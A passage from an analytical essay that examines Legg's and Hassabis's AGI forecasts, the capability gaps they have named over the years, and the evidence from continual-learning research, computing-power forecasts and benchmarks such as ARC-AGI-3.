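| Retrieval and notes | Leading commercial models | Text outside the model |
| Titans | 760 million parameters | Usually nothing |
| Hope | 1.3 billion from scratch, 8 billion adapted | Depends on the version |
| SEAL | 7 billion | Changed parameters |
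| Memory slots | 1.3 billion | Changed parameters |

Methods that change a network while it is in use have shown good results only in models far smaller than the leading ones. Companies no longer publish the full designs of their best models, so one of those models may already use such a method. But companies have practical reasons to be cautious about these methods. A model with fixed parameters can serve millions of people and has to pass its safety tests only once, whereas a model that learnt from each user would need a separate set of changes for each person and could pick up bad behaviour after testing.

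Researchers also lack a good standard test of learning on the job. METR's long tasks don't measure it, because an agent starts each one without any memory of the last. CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, comes closer. It gives a model material that it can't have seen in training, such as the rules of an invented legal system, and the model must then apply this material. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A task counted as solved only if the answer met every requirement. But CL-bench only tests what a model can learn from one context. A proper test would give an agent the same job for several months and compare its work on the hundredth day with its work on the first.

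### A method or a name

Neuroscience has mostly provided a good description of this gap in learning after training. DeepMind knew in advance from a theory of memory that a single slow-learning network would have trouble with new facts, and Legg used the same theory in 2023 to explain what language models lacked. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the clearest example of a method inspired by the brain, but it has not moved beyond small experiments.

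In the recent work, researchers often use terms borrowed from the brain for methods that engineers already had. Behrouz and colleagues point out that the Titans update is equivalent to gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, a standard way to train neural networks. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) goes further and describes an agent with "medium-term" and "long-term" memory. Both are stores of past prompts and responses, built from the same software with different settings for size and when to delete entries.

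Nested Learning takes more from neuroscience, but from a different part of it. Its blocks change at different rates, by analogy with fast and slow brain waves, and its memory is spread through the network, whereas Legg emphasised a separate memory system. Behrouz and colleagues chose to model the rapid strengthening of memories soon after learning, but not the later replay from the hippocampus to the cortex, which they consider at least as important.

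AI systems still need that replay more than any other part of the original theory. Agents now have fast stores, such as notes and saved conversations, but the model doesn't automatically learn from them. In 2016, Kumaran and colleagues were still asking how the brain chooses which old memories to mix with new ones. A developer who wants to train a model overnight on an agent's notes has to answer the same question, and the theory doesn't yet provide an answer.

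## What the founders have said is missing, year by year

Legg and Hassabis have named abilities that AI lacks for as long as they have been predicting AGI. They mention planning and creativity most often. Since 2009 they have added some abilities to the list and dropped a few, although sometimes they have only renamed one.

### The dated list

The 2009 and 2023 columns in the table are Legg's, and the others are Hassabis's. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Legg named one large gap, a machine equivalent of the cortex. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues described continual learning, the ability to master new tasks without forgetting old ones, as a significant challenge. They also listed four human abilities that AI still lacked and neuroscience might help supply. In 2023 Patel asked Legg on the Dwarkesh Podcast what the usual tests of language models failed to measure, and Legg named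 episodic memory and the understanding of streaming video.

Hassabis told *Wired* in February 2024 that planning, tool use and agent-like behaviour would not appear just because companies scaled up existing methods. In a January 2025 interview he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses as missing. The December 2025 column comes from Google DeepMind's podcast, and the January 2026 column comes from the Davos interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. The April column combines an interview with the podcast 20VC, which Versolexis transcribed, and Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, a conversation in front of start-up founders.

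| Gap | 2009 | 2017 | 2023 | 2024 | Jan 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | May 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for the cortex | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Planning | – | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Memory | – | Part | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Continual learning | – | Yes | Part | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
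| World models | – | Yes | Part | – | – | Yes | Yes | Part | – | – |
| Reasoning | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Consistency | – | – | Part | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Creativity | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

"Part" means the speaker named something closely related, such as search instead of planning. A dash means only that the speaker didn't mention the gap in the remarks described here, so a row of dashes doesn't show that the problem went away.

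This matters most for the last two columns, because coverage of Hassabis's statements in those months is mainly about his date. Marcus quotes his forecast from the Stanford talk in late May, "2030 plus or minus a year", but lists no obstacles. Tom's Guide listed gaps when it reported the new forecast in October, but took them from the April interview with Y Combinator. The one October entry comes from Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). It reports another version of Hassabis's Einstein test, in which an AI limited to what people knew in 1901 has to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. The table therefore can't show whether he thought any gap had closed when he moved his date to 2028–2029.

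### What stayed and what left

Four gaps from 2017 were still on the list in April 2026: planning, continual learning, world models and creativity. Memory is nearly a fifth gap. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues hoped to combine fast, episodic-like memory with slower learning in one system, but they treated this more as a promising line of research than as a missing ability.

Two other items from 2017, learning from a few examples and transferring knowledge between tasks, don't appear in the later lists. GPT-3 made a large difference to both in 2020, since a single network could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. But language models learn this efficiently only after very inefficient training, which for GPT-3 took far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

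The gap Legg identified in 2009 has mostly closed too, because language models do much of the abstract work he wanted from a substitute cortex. Models can now also interpret streaming video, his 2023 example, but they can't retain much of it. Hassabis told Y Combinator that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video if the system records everything. At that rate, a month of someone's waking life would take about 1.4 billion tokens.

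Reasoning is the clearest case of a gap that shrank from one list to the next. In January 2025 Hassabis listed reasoning as missing, without qualification. By December he said that models did think before answering but didn't reliably use the time to check their work, and that the field was perhaps "only 50% of the way there". In 2026 he spoke of *long-term* reasoning. The 50% is his impression, not a measurement, but the narrower complaint fits the progress of reasoning models over the same period.

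Inconsistency became a complaint only with language models. In 2015 DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game, so nobody expected the Breakout network to be good at anything else. A chatbot will attempt any question, which makes its weak spots obvious. Hassabis calls such systems "jagged intelligences" because they can win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and then fail an elementary logic problem that is worded unusually.

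Some of these failures have simple causes. A model may miscount the letters in a word because it receives text as tokens rather than separate letters. Others look more serious. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis named his AGI year* (2026) quotes Hassabis describing how a model playing chess considers a move, recognises it as a blunder, finds nothing better and plays it anyway. The AI Corner calls this a failure of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It looks at least as much like weak search, since the model judged the move correctly and then failed to find a better one.

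Hassabis also wants models to measure their own uncertainty. AlphaFold gives a confidence score with its predictions, but a language model's token probabilities don't measure how likely its answer is to be right. If asked for the capital of Australia, a model might divide its probability among answers that begin with "Canberra", "The" and "It", so none of the three would get a very high probability even if the model always went on to give the right city. On Google DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis said that models still sometimes answer when they shouldn't, and that this causes many of their false statements.

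### When the wording changes

Hassabis now uses the term "world models" for what he and his co-authors called an intuitive understanding of the physical world in 2017. He means models that capture cause and effect in the physical world. The early networks predicted how balls would bounce, and Genie 3 generates whole scenes that a user can walk through, but Hassabis still considers this understanding missing. In December 2025 he said that language contains more about the world than even linguists had imagined, but leaves out much about space, as well as sensory information such as smells or the angles of a robot's motors.

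"Long-term reasoning" and "long-term planning" are probably two names for one gap. Hassabis listed them as one item in January 2026, then in April mentioned the first to one interviewer and the second to another. His example at Davos was a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. He thinks a machine would need a world model to make such plans, because it has to imagine where each choice leads. The Atari player of 2015 was reactive, but agents can now complete a day's programming, so the gap has narrowed even though "planning" is still on the list.

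Memory and continual learning also overlap, but Hassabis separates them. On memory, he complains that models put everything into the context window, including things that are unimportant or wrong. Continual learning would change the model itself. In January 2026 Google released Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on a user's own data, and Hassabis described it to Kantrowitz as "baby steps". He wanted something deeper than data in the context window, and said that nobody had worked out the technique. According to The AI Corner, he said that the lack of continual learning is one of the things that stop agents from doing whole tasks unattended.

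Transfer may have returned to the list of missing abilities under the name of consistency. A person who understands a logic problem can still solve it when the wording changes, which is a small act of transfer. If models can't do that, one of the two gaps that seemed to close after 2017 is still partly open.

The founders still say creativity is missing, but their standard for it has become clearer and probably higher. In 2017 the goal was an agent that could solve problems people can't. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices arguably meets that description. Hassabis now wants a system that could invent Go if asked only for a beautiful game that people can learn in five minutes and play in an afternoon, but that takes many lifetimes to master. He would also like it to propose new mathematical problems as deep as the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar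 prize, which he considers "another level harder" than solving one.

He told Y Combinator in April that he had not yet seen AI make a truly major discovery. OpenAI had not yet released its 722 mathematical manuscripts, though those would be evidence of AI's ability to solve problems more than to choose them. He also conceded that nothing might be missing, and that a creative enough person who had mastered the tools could already get such results from today's models.

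### One or two breakthroughs

In February 2024 Hassabis told *Wired* that AGI would probably take several more innovations as well as the largest possible scale. By January 2026 his estimate was "one or two more big breakthroughs". He told Kantrowitz that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed he would guess not. In April he put the chance that AGI needs a big new idea at about 50–50, and doubted that it would need more than two.

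Hassabis is much surer that large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as Gemini, will be a key component of AGI. "Of that, I'm sure," he told Kantrowitz. He disagrees with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks language models are a dead end. Hassabis thinks the only open question is whether foundation models are the whole system or a part of it.

The AI Corner turned these remarks into the claim that the architecture of AGI is "90% solved". Hassabis gave no such percentage, and counting breakthroughs doesn't measure the work left, because some take much more work than others to produce results. Backpropagation became well known in 1986, but AlexNet came 26 years later and also required much faster chips and a large set of labelled pictures. The transformer changed language research within about two years.

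His estimate of one or two is also lower than the number of gaps on his list, so it makes sense only if he expects ordinary improvements to close some of them or a single idea to close several. A shared solution seems plausible for memory and continual learning, since a good way to move selected experiences into the parameters would help with both.

Hassabis also has a commercial interest in this view, because Google sells foundation models and benefits if they are essential to AGI. He has said that if AGI needs more inventions, he would back DeepMind to make them. He may be right on both points, but his odds deserve more weight where people outside the company give similar ones.

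Legg was more confident in 2023. He told Patel that he saw fairly clear ways to fix most of the models' shortcomings, including their false statements, their memory and their grasp of video. He saw no big blockers, just more research to do. EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023), a summary of the interview, presents episodic memory as the main obstacle to getting from language models to AGI. This is compatible with Legg's confidence, since the main obstacle can still be manageable.

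The founders may also differ less than they appear to. Legg expected a change in architecture to solve the memory problem, and Hassabis might well call that a breakthrough. But two and a half years later, Hassabis described parts of memory as still unsolved, so progress along the clear way forward has been slow.

### Do the gaps fit the dates?

In the January 2025 interview, Hassabis listed the missing abilities and immediately forecast that AGI was probably three to five years away. Later that year he said five to ten. It is unclear how he could know that the work will take about four years, since nobody knows how hard a research problem is until someone solves it, and he doesn't claim that his list is complete. The problems are also old. Researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s, and psychologists demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989.

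The objection is stronger when the gaps are considered separately, because AGI requires closing all of them. If each of the four gaps left from 2017 has an 80% chance of closing by 2030, and the gaps are independent, the chance that all four close by then is only 41%. With seven gaps, it falls to 21%. People who forecast AGI as a single event can easily overlook this, so it would be useful to ask them first for a date for each gap.

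In practice the gaps are not independent. A better world model would help with planning, for example. If a single discovery closed all the gaps, the chance would stay at 80%. The right figure is somewhere between 80% and the figure for independent gaps, and the more the problems have in common, the closer it is to 80%.

Marcus also finds it inconsistent that in January 2026 Hassabis called current systems nowhere near the creativity his definition of AGI requires, yet by late May had brought his date forward to about 2030. The table shows that in April Hassabis again named, in full or in part, every gap from January, though he already saw a very good chance of AGI within five years. The agents that changed his mind are good evidence of progress in planning, but weaker evidence about creativity or continual learning.

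The best reply is that earlier gaps closed faster than people expected. Hassabis said in the interview on Versolexis that most areas were ahead of where he thought they would be, and that Genie would have amazed him five or ten years earlier. The table only partly supports this reply. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues named six broad gaps: physical understanding, efficient learning, transfer, planning, continual learning and creativity. Two of the six dropped off the list in nine years. If the other four closed independently at the same rate, each would have about a 13% chance of closing in the next three years, and the chance of all four closing would be about one in 4,000.

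That number is far too low to take seriously, because reaching it means counting planning as no nearer to a solution in 2026 than in 2017. But it shows that few gaps have closed, so the reply has to rely on gaps getting smaller. Planning, reasoning and world models have improved a great deal. Continual learning has improved much less, and the methods that change a model's parameters during use have worked well only in small models. If AGI can't arrive until the slowest gap closes, rapid progress on the others is little help in predicting the date.

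A second reply is that giving a probability doesn't require a schedule for solving each problem. People can reasonably expect a large, well-funded field to solve a problem without knowing how. This reply fits Legg's forecast well, because a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 leaves an equal chance that some gap will still be open then.

It works less well for Hassabis, who told 20VC that he too has a probability distribution in mind. Suppose his "very good chance" within five years means 80%. He puts the odds that existing methods are enough at 50%, and if they are, AGI within five years might be 90% likely. To reach 80% overall, it would have to be 70% likely even if they aren't, when someone would first have to discover one or two big ideas, test them at scale and build them into a working system. Hassabis has some reason to expect this to go quickly, since AI tools for coding and mathematics now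 help the leading laboratories build their next models. Faster research shortens the work, but we still don't know how long it will take. The two to three years he gave in October would require even more optimism.

### Google DeepMind's measure of progress

This would be easier to settle if researchers could measure how much of each gap remains. In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a way to do so in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Legg co-wrote. The framework draws on psychology and neuroscience to divide general intelligence into ten abilities.

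| Ability | What it covers | Closest gap named by the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the environment | Streaming video |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | None |
| Attention | Concentrating on what matters | Part of memory: storing only what is important |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching | Continual learning |
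| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Memory |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Reasoning |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking | Knowing when it is unsure |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between tasks | Planning |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields | Part of reasoning |
| Social cognition | Understanding other people and responding to them | None |

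The matches in the last column are approximate. To apply the framework, researchers would test a system on a range of tasks for each ability, using questions it can't have seen in training. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults and work out where the system falls in the range of human results. This produces a profile of ten results, which would show a jagged intelligence, whereas an average could hide a very poor memory behind excellent reasoning.

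Google DeepMind judged that existing tests were weakest for five of the abilities: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests through Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Learning, metacognition and executive functions correspond to continual learning, knowing when to be unsure and planning. The founders' forecasts therefore depend heavily on progress in areas that their own company thinks are poorly measured.

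Creativity and world models are not among the ten abilities, although several of the ten draw on them. Comparing machines with a representative sample of adults also suits Legg's definition of minimal AGI much better than Hassabis's, because a system could match a typical adult on all ten and still be unable to work out relativity.

Hassabis's test for his own definition is the Einstein test, and he told Y Combinator that "maybe we should just run that test". It would be difficult to run fairly, because the model could learn only from text written by 1901, which is far less than today's models use, and a single later physics paper in the training data could reveal the answer.

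## Sound reasoning or coincidence

None of the dates the founders now give for AGI has arrived. Legg gives a 50% chance by 2028. Hassabis said 2030, plus or minus a year, in May 2026, and then two to three years, or 2028–2029, in October. People who say these forecasts have held up can only mean that the dates still look plausible, and Marcus doesn't accept that. Only Legg's original forecast date, 2025, has passed, and few people think AGI arrived then.

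### Four explanations

The founders' dates for AGI still look plausible, even though most of the recent progress came from language models rather than brain-inspired agents. The table lists four possible reasons and what we should find if each is right.

| Explanation | What we should find |
|---|---|
| The date rested on computing power and data | A change of method would leave the date alone, but slower growth in computing would move it |
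| People remember the forecast because it still looks good | Others who reasoned the same way gave many different dates, and some have already failed |
| Wide ranges and a flexible definition protect it | Almost nothing that happened by 2026 could have refuted it |
| The founders helped to bring the date closer | Progress would have been clearly slower without DeepMind and the investment it attracted |

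Several of these could be true at once.

### Would another method have moved the date?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) propose a test for forecasts that extrapolate a trend. The test is to imagine that history had gone differently in some way the forecast ignores, and to ask whether the forecast would still make sense. If it wouldn't, it depends on an unstated assumption.

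Legg doesn't mention any particular network in his argument, so he assumes that if Google's researchers had never invented the transformer, someone would have found another design that kept improving with more computation and data. This is plausible. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao presented Mamba, a language model without attention, and reported that it matched transformers about twice its size. But they worked only with small models and already knew that scaling worked, so we can't infer from their success how long the search would have taken without the transformer.

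Legg's date did not depend on neuroscientists discovering useful algorithms. He chose 2025 before he worked in neuroscience. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he wrote that he had met far more neuroscience in 2009 than ever before, yet his most likely year stayed the same. His average moved to 2028, but he said he had only worked out his probabilities more carefully and had not become more pessimistic. Brain-inspired algorithms mattered more to Hassabis, whose date depended on a shortcut from neuroscience.

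Other changes would have moved Legg's date a long way. Flat AI budgets would have delayed today's largest training runs by more than twenty years. If machine learning had needed thirty years to replace the cortex, rather than the ten he guessed, AGI in the 2020s would have been very unlikely no matter how fast computers became.

We can use computing power to predict when people will have the means to search for an algorithm, but not when they will find it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", meaning a lot of ordinary work, and insight. A manager can estimate fairly well when a team will finish a video game, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Making faster chips is mostly grind. Armstrong and Sotala criticise forecasts of the type "Moore's law hence AI", because a forecaster who relies on grind has to show that AI needs no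 new insight. Legg never showed this, though in 2009 he named the missing algorithm and guessed separately when it would come.

A better argument for reasoning from computing power is that when it grows fast, the date is only moderately uncertain even if researchers know little about how hard the problem is. Suppose they must run a certain number of experiments to find the right algorithm, and their estimate of that number could be too low by a factor of 1,000. If they can run 1.5 times as many experiments each year as the year before, which is roughly what better chips alone allow, an error that large delays them by 17 years. If they can run 3.75 times as many, because both chips and spending are growing, the delay is only about five years.

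But this argument works only if people find the algorithm by trying things, because cheap computation doesn't help researchers test an idea nobody has had. The history of language models fits the argument fairly well, since many of the gains came from small improvements that researchers found by experiment. Continual learning may be different, because researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and have had vastly more computing power each decade since.

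### Other forecasts from computing power

Legg took his reasoning from Kurzweil, and his thesis also cited Moravec, so both men's forecasts are a good check on the method.

| Forecaster | Estimate of the brain's speed, in operations per second | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | A fast enough supercomputer before 2010; people disagree about his date for AI |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 |
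| Legg, 2009 | 10¹⁶, or perhaps 100 times more | AGI most likely in 2025, 2028 on average |
| Cotra, 2020 | About 10¹⁵ | 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 |

In his book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the brain's speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He was right about the supercomputer and, if a games console counts, about the personal computer. In 2003 engineers at Virginia Tech built a machine that fast from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million. By 2020 a $500 console could do as many operations a second, though neither machine was anything like an AGI.

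People disagree about when Moravec expected strong AI. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, criticises the whole tradition through a series of imaginary conversations, the first of which has Moravec predicting strong AI for about 2010. Readers objected that Moravec had given that date only for the hardware. One thought he had expected intelligent machines between 2010 and 2030, and another put his date at 2028. The method has already failed once if Yudkowsky is right about Moravec, but if the readers are right, it gave Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg almost the same date.

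Even then, the agreement would be weak evidence, because Legg had read the other two. Kurzweil's date is also for a different event. He has bet on a version of the Turing test with two-hour interviews. That is much harder than the five-minute test Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. According to *The Singularity Is Far*, a sceptical post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Kurzweil gives 2045 for far larger changes, such as people uploading their brains to computers.

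Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 1,000 times Moravec's. At the rate the fastest computers improved between 2009 and 2020, a 1,000-fold improvement would take about 14 years. Two people using the same graph and argument could therefore disagree by that long about when the hardware would be ready, depending on whose estimate they chose.

### The record of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had collected from writing since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of the range if the forecaster gave one, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

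The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. About a third put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for a popular theory that people tend to predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

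Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but that comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The samples were small, but the tendency to predict AI about twenty years ahead seemed real, and it was strongest among AGI researchers like Legg.

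The habit of always predicting that AI is 16 to 25 years away could explain Legg's first forecast, but not why he kept to it. Around 2001, when he says he formed his beliefs, 2025 was 24 years away. DeepMind's original estimate of twenty years also fits the habit. But someone with this habit would have said 2039 to 2048 in 2023, and Legg still said 2028.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the database with 65 predictions. AGI researchers who had made predictions since 2000 gave a median date of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. The median was similar among AGI researchers in the interview series where Legg gave his 10%, 50% and 90% dates in 2011. It was 2031, three years after Legg's 2028. AI Impacts also found that public statements tend to give earlier dates than surveys, by about a decade, perhaps because people with exciting views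 are more likely to publish them.

Legg's date was therefore ordinary for his small field. If AGI arrives around 2030, a whole group of optimists will look perceptive, and he will stand out mainly because he co-founded a famous laboratory and wrote his forecast down every year. Interviewers have little reason to ask about the forecasts that failed. This supports the view that we remember his date partly because it still looks good. But the group would still have done better than other AI researchers, perhaps partly because it reasoned from computing power.

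### Cotra's estimate and Yudkowsky's criticism

In 2020 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her report used "biological anchors", which are estimates, based on biology, of the computation needed to train such a system. One anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. The largest is all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution, which she put at around 10⁴¹ operations.

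Cotra combined several anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic improvements. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, so her dates aren't exactly comparable with Legg's.

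Developers have already passed Cotra's lifetime anchor. Chinchilla's training in 2022 took about 6 × 10²³ operations, estimated from its parameters and tokens, which is a little over half the anchor. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about ten times as many in 2024. Neither model was an AGI, which supports Cotra's decision to give this anchor little weight. It is also a reason not to read too much into Legg's similar threshold, training on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

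Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that the better an AI's designers understand intelligence, the less computation they need. They might succeed knowing very little if they had enough computing power, or need only a modest computer if they knew enough, so the brain's speed is a poor guide to the computation required. The brain also uses slow cells working in parallel, and a computer working in sequence might do the same job with far fewer operations. He still expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

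His criticism applies to Legg too. A date can turn out right even if the argument for it gives no good reason to choose that year. Cotra and Legg both reasoned from growing computing power, but their 50% dates are 24 years apart.

Cotra's reasoning from computing power was a good guide to what would drive progress but a poor guide to the year. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her report with getting the importance of scaling right and predicting the AI boom. In 2022 she moved her median date earlier, to 2040. Legg's argument also identified what would drive progress, so his closer date needs another explanation, such as luck or better judgement about algorithms.

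### How much the wide range explains

Legg's 90% range in 2009 was 18 years wide, so it would have fitted many outcomes. The width isn't a fault if he was that uncertain, but it means he deserves less credit if he is right.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2029. The log-normal curve that fits Legg's 2009 dates gives that year about a 5% chance. Someone who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly over the next hundred years would have given it 1%, so Legg would have done about five times better. But if the century were split into five twenty-year stretches and five people each picked a different one at random, one of them would have done as well as Legg. Legg's 2011 answers were vaguer, and the curve that fits them gives 2029 only about a 3% chance.

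Legg's definition also gives him some protection. When he predicted AGI for 2025, he added that sceptics would deny it when it happened. He was probably right about them, but the remark also gives him an answer to anyone who says in 2030 that AGI hasn't arrived. His later test for minimal AGI leaves less room for this defence, because a critic only has to find an ordinary mental task that most people can do and the machine can't. Hassabis's definition leaves even less, since it would be hard to pretend that a machine had produced a new theory of physics.

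Vagueness can explain why nobody has refuted these forecasts, but not why 2028 seems more believable in 2026 than it did in 2011, when machines could barely recognise a cat in a photograph. The forecast became more plausible because AI improved quickly, though it could easily have improved slowly.

### Did the founders bring the date closer?

DeepMind's work changed the field that its founders were making predictions about. AlphaGo persuaded many people that AI was advancing fast. DeepMind's success also led to the creation of a rival, OpenAI. In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better if Google didn't do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December, and it later trained the GPT models. If DeepMind's founders started this race, they may have helped make their own forecast come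 true.

Patel asked Legg in 2023 where AI would be without DeepMind. Legg accepted that DeepMind had sped things up, perhaps "a bit", and said it could take on bigger projects than most academic groups. But he thought others would have done much of the same work before long. He pointed out that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped attract investment to the field. He said that good ideas are often "in the air", and that a researcher about to publish may find that someone else has just had a similar idea.

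Different labs sometimes develop similar methods at the same time. When DeepMind published AlphaGo in January 2016, Facebook had its own, much weaker Go program that also combined a neural network with tree search. Years later, DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar ways to train reasoning models in the same month. Researchers outside DeepMind also made the discoveries that mattered most to language models. Google researchers developed the transformer, and OpenAI was the first to scale it up greatly.

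Legg has some reason to prefer this answer. He had worried about the dangers of AGI since before DeepMind existed, so it would have been uncomfortable to say yes when Patel asked whether companies founded with safety in mind had mainly made AGI come sooner. Still, the effect is probably too small to explain the forecast. If the spending boom had started two years later without DeepMind, AGI might also arrive about two years later, a small change compared with Legg's 18-year range.

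If Legg is right that others would soon have done the same work, that also supports the explanation based on computing power. It suggests that many groups were responding to the same cheap computation and growing supply of data, so it didn't matter much which succeeded first.

### Legg's intermediate predictions

Predictions about the years before AGI are a better test, because we can already check them. Legg's forecasts for supercomputers were fairly accurate, and he was roughly right that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex by 2019. He was also right that neuroscientists who studied the cortex would be of little use to AGI designers for at least five years. But he was wrong that neuroscientists would settle within a year or two which kind of reinforcement learning the brain uses.

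In 2023 Legg told Patel what to expect if AGI was on course for 2028. Models would become more factual and more up to date, and they would handle images, sound and video. He expected people to remember this last change as the next landmark. Models did improve in all these ways, but reasoning models and agents that can work for hours have since become at least as important. Legg had said that models should reason step by step, but he didn't name this as the next landmark.

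In his most specific prediction, made on 31 December 2011, he expected to see an impressive proto-AGI within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, control of movement and language, essentially all learnt rather than programmed in, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

Nobody had built such a system by the end of 2019. Separate machines had learnt each ability. The best candidate is Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022. It combined vision, language and movement in one network.

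There is a good case that Legg was nearly right. Gato's network had 1.2 billion parameters, fewer than the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019. The transformer was also available by then. A well-funded laboratory could probably have built something like Gato by the deadline, so the necessary technology arrived about when Legg expected.

But he predicted that he would see a proto-AGI, not that someone could have built one. Gato was more than two years late and couldn't process sound. It also learnt mainly by imitating examples. DeepMind had to train it further on demonstrations of a new task, and learning from demonstrations is easier than solving a new problem unaided. Gemini could process sound by December 2023, but DeepMind didn't present a version that controlled robots until March 2025. On a strict reading, the milestone was about five years late.

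If we count Gato, the work took about 30% longer than Legg expected. If the rest of the way to AGI also takes 30% longer, his average date of 2028 becomes late 2032. On the strict reading, it becomes 2038. Slow progress at this stage doesn't mean every stage will be slow, but the result doesn't favour 2028 over the early 2030s.

### Learning many games

In 2011 an interviewer asked Legg what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He said we would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from a stream of perceptions and "transfer understanding across games". DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent learnt many games from pixels, but it used a separate network for each, so nothing it learnt in one could help it in another.

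A benchmark from 2026 comes closer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player can press a few keys or select a square, but isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, work out how to win and then plan how to do it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also lists memory among the required abilities, so the games test two of the abilities the founders said were missing, planning and memory.

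The score depends on how many actions the player uses. For each level that an AI finishes, the basic formula is:

- score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the median successful person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation says people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. Most people would still score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

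In a preview of the benchmark, the best AI system was a convolutional network that used reinforcement learning, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). It scored 12.58% and was much more like DeepMind's old Atari agent than a chatbot. Since the full release, systems built on language models have taken the lead. The scores in the table are for a set of games that developers can't see.

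| Model | Date, 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official launch version | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### Why the harness matters so much

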